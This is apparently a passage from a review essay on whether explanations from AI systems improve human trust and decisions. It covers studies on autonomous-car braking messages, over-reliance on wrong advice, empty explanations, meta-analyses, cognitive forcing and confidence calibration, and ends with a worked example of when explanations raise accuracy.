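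Drivers who heard only that the car was braking drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times on average, but felt the least positive about the drive. Koo and colleagues suggest that the longer message was too much to process, and that the message that mentioned only braking encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car. Drivers accepted the system more when the message included the reason.

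The safety result is weaker than it looks. Giving the reason improved driving only when the car also announced the braking, and "Obstacle ahead" alone was no better than silence. Each group had only 16 drivers. Only one of the six safety measures, road-edge incidents, showed a significant effect, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing six measures. The researchers describe no false alarms, so the experiment can't show whether drivers would accept unnecessary braking because the car gave a reason for it.

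The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its content. In DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan reports that explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted. This finding concerns only trust, and later explanations may still help a driver predict the next stop or an investigator understand a collision.

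In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), some participants explained what a vehicle did and others rated the explanations. Raters preferred explanations that mentioned a purpose over counterfactual ones. Such preferences are a poor guide to accuracy, because people would probably also like "to avoid a collision" as an explanation for the evolved braking controller, which had no such goal.

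### Accepting wrong advice

Explanations can also persuade people to accept errors. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of explanation for advice on managing diabetes, one stating the rule behind the advice and the other giving an example. The rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. But both kinds seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was incorrect, and neither improved their decisions compared with advice alone.

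*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that participants who could discuss the system's advice through a conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more than those who used a dashboard of explanations. Both groups still over-relied on it, and conversation powered by a language model made this worse. Participants who trusted the system more were also less likely to keep a correct first decision when the system contradicted it. Interfaces like that of Yin and colleagues, in which a language model answers questions about a controller, may carry the same risk.

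*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found the same pattern in an experiment with dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more were more willing to accept correct advice and less able to resist incorrect advice. Trust accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in how strongly they relied on the system, so a questionnaire about trust would have predicted a particular doctor's behaviour poorly.

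Even an explanation with no content may have such an effect. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. For five pages, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told that the researcher was in a rush, and 93% when told only that the researcher had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier. For twenty pages, 24% agreed with or without this empty reason.

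In a 2019 laboratory study, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested explanations that contained no information in a program that recommends food. Participants who received these empty explanations reported levels of trust similar to those of participants who received real ones. The study had 30 people in three groups, which is too few to show that the two kinds are equally effective. But it shows why an experiment on explanations should include an empty one. If trust rises as much with the empty explanation, the reasons in the real one did not cause the increase.

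### Results across many studies

In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they give in the text. Explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

The results also differed far more between studies than chance would explain. Given the reported spread, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 0.4. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether people relied on the right outputs.

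Trust can depend on facts unrelated to the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents how an app had calculated their carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the details, but they trusted the app mainly because researchers had made it and no company was trying to profit from it.

In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined the results of experiments on classification tasks. People did better with explained AI advice, but the explanations were not the decisive reason. An experiment that compares explained advice with no advice can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the advice alone may have helped. Haag also found that the measured effect of explanations depended on the studies' risk of bias and hardly at all on the type of explanation.

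*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a later, larger analysis that separates the two comparisons. It compares explained advice with no advice across 4,589 participants, and explained with unexplained advice across 7,706. Explained advice was again associated with better performance than no advice.

Even when advice helps, a person and a system together may do worse than one of them alone. A 2024 analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and others found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from this analysis and proposes that researchers test how people learn from feedback and explanations. Most of the experiments described here were short, and a driver who uses the same controller for years might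 learn things from its explanations that the participants could not.

### Reducing over-reliance

Making people think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called designs that do this cognitive forcing. For example, users may have to make their own decision before seeing the system's advice, or wait for the advice to appear. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

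In the same experiment, cognitive forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. Cau and Spano (2025) found nearly the opposite for explanations of single outputs. When the system was wrong and reported low confidence, these explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among those with a high one. The experiments had different designs, so their results don't contradict each other. But they make it risky to assume that people who enjoy thinking hard will use an explanation well, because they may instead find reasons in it to agree with the system.

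Reliable information about confidence may help users more than reasons do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave 110 participants advice from AI systems that differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Four of the systems were right 66% of the time. After seeing their advice, participants were right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the system, and did better when its confidence was more informative. A fifth system was right only 55% of the time, yet its users also reached 78%. Each system had only 21 to 23 participants, but the difference is large, and the best groups did better than either they or their systems had done alone.

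A system can also be used without asking people to judge its advice. As its subtitle indicates, *Beyond AI advice* argues for combining independent human and AI judgements. The manager would record her decision without seeing the system's recommendation, so it could not influence her, and a program would then combine the two. The rejected applicant might find the result harder to explain, since neither the manager nor the system would have made the decision alone.

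Most of these remedies suit the manager better than the driver. The manager can write down her decision before seeing the system's advice, but a driver has no time to do that in the second before the car brakes. The driver would have to learn beforehand what the controller does, for instance by predicting its braking in a simulator and then seeing the result.

### Fuzzy rules and drones

The experiments above used formulas, single rules, examples, spoken messages and conversations. None tested whether fuzzy rules help people predict a system or notice its errors, and the survey by Razak and colleagues recorded only opinions. The closest evidence is the diabetes experiment, in which rules slightly improved understanding but did not improve decisions. Fuzzy explanations might do better because their words are familiar, or worse because several rules apply at once.

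*Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuzzy system that helps an operator plan missions for a swarm of drones. One of its rules would postpone a task if the risk is high and the priority low. Reinforcement learning could adjust the fuzzy sets and the weights of the rules within fixed limits, but not the structure of the rules. The system would explain each recommendation in ordinary language and warn the operator when it was less certain.

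Özcan and colleagues hypothesise that operators will understand situations better, trust the system more and make better decisions. They plan to test this in simulated search and rescue missions with operators of varying experience. They also recognise that learning might make the fuzzy sets less intuitive even if the rules keep their wording. Their literature search returned 127 results on explainable AI and the coordination of drone swarms, but only eight specifically examined explainable decision-making for swarms.

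A fair test would include missions in which the recommendation is wrong. If the explanations raised trust equally for good and bad recommendations, they would have made operators more compliant but no better at judging when to trust the system. One group should also see the same rules after learning has shifted the fuzzy sets.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how hard it is to check an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 731 people solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. An explanation saves little effort in a simple maze, which people can easily solve alone, but it can reduce over-reliance in a hard maze if it makes the route easy to check. People had less reason to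 use an explanation when it was hard to follow or when the reward for a right answer was small.

Some kinds of explanation succeed partly because users can check them. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory workers inspecting electronic products, and radiologists examining chest X-rays, did better when a heat map marked the part of the image that had influenced the AI. A worker can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect. Users could not check the apartment formula this way, because seeing that it valued a bathroom at $350,000 did not tell them whether that value was right.

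The workers and radiologists were also experts in their tasks, unlike most participants in online experiments. An expert knows what a defect looks like and can reject a mark in the wrong place. But the dermatologists were experts too, and they had difficulty resisting incorrect advice.

Explanations also take effort to read. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explainability, found that heat maps helped people in complex visual tasks, while giving several kinds of explanation at once increased mental load. In some studies, explanations slowed people down or failed to increase trust. Cau (2025) points out that experiments on AI-assisted decisions rarely measure mental load, and that people tend to agree with a system more when its stated accuracy is high. Two experiments using the same explanations can therefore produce different results if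 only one tells participants how accurate the system is.

Finally, the effect of an explanation depends on how often the system is right. In the invented example, explanations raised the manager's acceptance of right recommendations from 75% to 90%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 70%. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, her accuracy changes by

0.15p − 0.30(1 − p)

Explanations raise the manager's accuracy only if the system is right more than two thirds of the time. With a system that is right 80% of the time, they raise her accuracy from 72% to 78%. With one that is right half the time, they lower it from 67.5% to 60%. An experimenter would conclude that explanations help if they used the first system and that explanations do harm if they used the second, even though the manager responded to them in the same way.
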